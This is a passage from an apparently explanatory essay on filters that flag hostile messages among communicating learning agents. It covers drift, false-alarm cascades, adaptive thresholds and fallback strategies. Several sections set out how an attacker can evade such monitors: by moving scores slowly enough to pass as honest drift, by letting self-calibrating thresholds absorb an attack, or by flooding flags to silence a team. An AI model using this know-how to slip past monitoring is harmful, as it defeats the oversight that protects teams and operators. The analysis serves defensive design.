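| Share of flags that are correct | 8.7% | 0.9% |

Before the drift, the filter helps the team if an average correct flag prevents at least 10.5 times as much harm as a false alarm causes. Afterwards, it has to prevent at least 105 times as much. At the traffic junction, a crash is about 50 times as bad as a needless stop. If each false alarm caused a needless stop, the filter would go from helping the team to hurting it, even if every correct flag prevented a crash.

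Counting flags per sender distinguishes the attacker from honest senders much more clearly. In an episode with an attacker, the hostile sender receives about 513 flags, while each honest sender receives about 5 before the drift and 54 after it. A designer could therefore replace messages only from senders with unusually high counts. This works less well when an attacker lies rarely or when drift affects one honest sender more than the others.

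### When replacements cause more false alarms

A false alarm can also cause more false alarms. If the reconstructor replaces an honest warning with a poor estimate, the receiver may drive somewhere the team has rarely been. Its teammates then observe an unusual situation and send unusual but honest messages, which the detector is more likely to flag.

A simple model shows how quickly this could grow. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate without this feedback, and let each false alarm cause $k$ others on average. The total is

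$$f + kf + k^2f + \dots = \frac{f}{1-k}$$

as long as $k$ is below 1. With $f$ = 1%, a value of $k$ = 0.5 doubles the rate to 2%, and $k$ = 0.9 raises it to 10%. If $k$ reaches 1, the false alarms keep multiplying until most messages are flagged or the episode ends.

Training the reconstructor to leave honest messages unchanged keeps $k$ low for familiar messages, but that training includes no examples of a new code. The reconstructor may change a message in the new code into something closer to the old code, and receivers that have since learned the new code could misread the result. Piazza and Behzadan's filter rejected messages without replacing them, so their experiment didn't test this.

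### How hard gradual change is to notice

A designer who knew that drift had begun could switch off the filter or retrain it. Research on out-of-distribution detection, which aims to recognise conditions unlike those in training, shows how hard gradual change is to catch. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. These are the results for the detector with the highest AUC on each type of change:

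| Change | AUC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay, out of 334 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift in observations | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Sudden change in dynamics | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Gradual change in dynamics | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

The long delays are partly due to the threshold. The best detector for changes in dynamics raised an alarm only when a score exceeded the highest score in a set of normal data. Another method detected the gradual change after 81 steps on average, but its AUC was only 0.799. These tests used a single agent in a single environment, so the figures may not carry over to teams that exchange messages.

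In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) added slowly growing errors to the observations of four simulated robots and tested detectors that monitored how well a network predicted each robot's next observation. For each detector and robot, detection of this drift went from almost never to almost always over a narrow range of drift speeds. The one-legged robot often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At one drift speed, it fell after 25 steps on average, while detection needed about 50 steps of data.

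Hong also found that errors that rose and fell in a regular cycle were undetectable at every strength tested. The comparison with steady drift is uneven, however, because by the end of an episode the drift had grown to as much as 700 times the peak of the cyclical error at the same nominal strength.

The difficulty arises partly because many detectors judge each step separately. Nasvytis and colleagues found that leading detectors missed disturbances in which each error resembled the previous ones, as with a dirty lens. Their detector computes features such as autocorrelation from a series of observations, and a version that accumulates evidence over time detects disturbances in fewer steps.

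A system that detects a change must also determine whether to react. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can you trust your Agent?* that a safety monitor shouldn't intervene if the agent can still do its task, and they show that it is difficult to tell harmless unfamiliar events from dangerous ones.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

If drift has raised the scores of honest messages, the simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. Conformal methods choose the threshold from recorded data. With 999 honest scores and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, it is the 990th-lowest score. The next honest message then has at most a 1% probability of exceeding it. This guarantee requires old and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and drift violates that condition.

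The guarantee covers false alarms, not detection. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, nevertheless describe their conformal threshold as guaranteeing a detection rate. They calibrate it only on normal data, so the guarantee holds only if abnormal scores are at least as high as normal ones. With a single network, guaranteeing 95% detection this way would require a threshold that 95% of normal events also exceed. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, which they reduce by requiring five networks to agree.

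One way to handle drift is to give more weight to old examples that resemble current ones. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) shows that this limits how low the p-value, which measures how unusual a message is, can go, and that adding randomness avoids the limit but makes decisions inconsistent. For example, if only 20 old messages are similar enough to count, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 5%, so the detector cannot flag any message at a 1% false-alarm rate. Reweighting can help when familiar messages become more common, but not when the team adopts a new code, because no old message then resembles the new ones in meaning.

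A detector can instead adjust its threshold after every message. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses the rule

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $q_t$ is the threshold, $e_t$ is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target alarm rate and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Each alarm raises the threshold and each quiet step lowers it slightly. The long-run alarm rate stays at $\alpha$ as long as the threshold remains within bounds.

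After a sudden, lasting rise of $\delta$ in the scores, the rule produces about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms. With $\eta$ = 0.05, a rise of 2 leads to about 40 extra alarms before the alarm rate returns to normal. A designer wants this after a harmless change of code, but the same thing happens if an attacker causes the rise, so the alarm rate returns to normal while the attack continues.

Slow changes raise the alarm rate even less. If scores rise by $c$ per step, the alarm rate rises by only $c/\eta$, however large the total change becomes. In a simulation with a target alarm rate of 10%, Atarmla raised the scores gradually by eight standard deviations, and the alarm rate over a sliding window never exceeded 14%. A sudden rise half that size pushed it to 26%.

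Calibrating on a batch of recent messages has a similar weakness. Suppose one of ten senders is hostile, its messages all score higher than the honest ones, and the designer sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of all recent messages. That 1% contains only a tenth of the hostile sender's messages, so the rest pass.

### An attacker disguised as drift

A better adjustment rule can't fully solve this problem. Atarmla proves that if a detector must tolerate any honest drift of up to $v$ per step, it can't reliably detect some attacks that move scores by up to $2v$ per step. Suppose honest scores are falling by $v$ per step and an attacker adds $2v$ per step. The observed scores rise by $v$ per step, as they would under a permitted honest drift. Any rule that flagged this attack more often than its false-alarm limit allows would also exceed that limit for the honest drift.

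For example, if $v$ is 0.001 standard deviations per step, an attacker imitating honest drift can raise its scores by only 0.06 standard deviations in a 60-step episode. If the detector carries its adjusted threshold from one episode to the next, the attacker can raise them by 6 over 100 episodes, or by 12 if the honest scores would have fallen as fast as the rule permits.

The result assumes that the detector sees only the scores. A designer could require most senders' scores to rise together before the threshold moves, which would limit what one attacker could do. But this rule would keep rejecting messages from an honest replacement teammate whose code differed from everyone else's.

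### Retraining the filter or fixing the code

Retraining can adapt both the detector and the reconstructor to a new code, but it requires recent messages known to be honest. A designer can generate these in simulation. Messages recorded from a deployed team may include some from an attacker, and a filter trained on those as honest examples will learn to accept them. Retraining Xue and colleagues' filter would also require a newly trained attacker.

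A designer who controls updates can avoid much of the problem by freezing the agents' policies between releases and issuing a new filter with each policy update. Alternatively, the designer can penalise agents during training for sending messages that the current filter would reject. This would keep the team's messages similar to those the filter already accepts, but limit what the team could learn to express.

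*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* uses symbolic messages whose meanings can't change with further training. Each object, attribute and value has a fixed vector, and the sender combines these vectors by fixed mathematical operations. A receiver can reverse the operations and look up the closest entry in the shared dictionary, so a new teammate only needs the dictionary. How often each message is sent can still change, so a detector that flags rare messages would remain vulnerable.

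Training can also prepare learned codes for change. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) finds that agents from larger populations are better understood by agents they have never met. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) suggests adding channel noise and regularly replacing agents during training. A filter trained on messages from such a population should raise fewer false alarms when honest messages change, because its training data would be more varied. But accepting a wider range of messages could also give an attacker more plausible lies to choose from.

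### Falling back on the receiver's own observation

When the filter becomes unreliable, receivers can ignore all messages and act on what they observe themselves. How much this costs depends on the task. Chauhan and Bera compared agents that trained without messages with pairs that used four learned symbols or four symbols with meanings fixed by the designers:

| Task | Success without messages | Learned symbols | Designed symbols |
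|---|---|---|---|
| Two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Two arms move a bar, and one can't see the bar or the target | 49.4% | 56.2% | 93.6% |
| A drone directs a ground vehicle | 0% | 98.3% | 99.9% |

The humanoids can feel each other's movements through the object, so losing messages barely affects their performance. The ground vehicle has no other source of information about the goal. A scripted controller reached 24.2% without messages, so the vehicle's 0% partly reflects what it learned to do without them. As with replaced messages, a team that may have to act without messages should probably train for it.

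An attacker can also exploit the fallback. If many flags cause receivers to ignore everyone, a hostile sender can silence the whole team by sending obviously abnormal messages. Receivers can prevent this by ignoring only the senders that stand out, and using the full fallback only when flags rise across most of the team.
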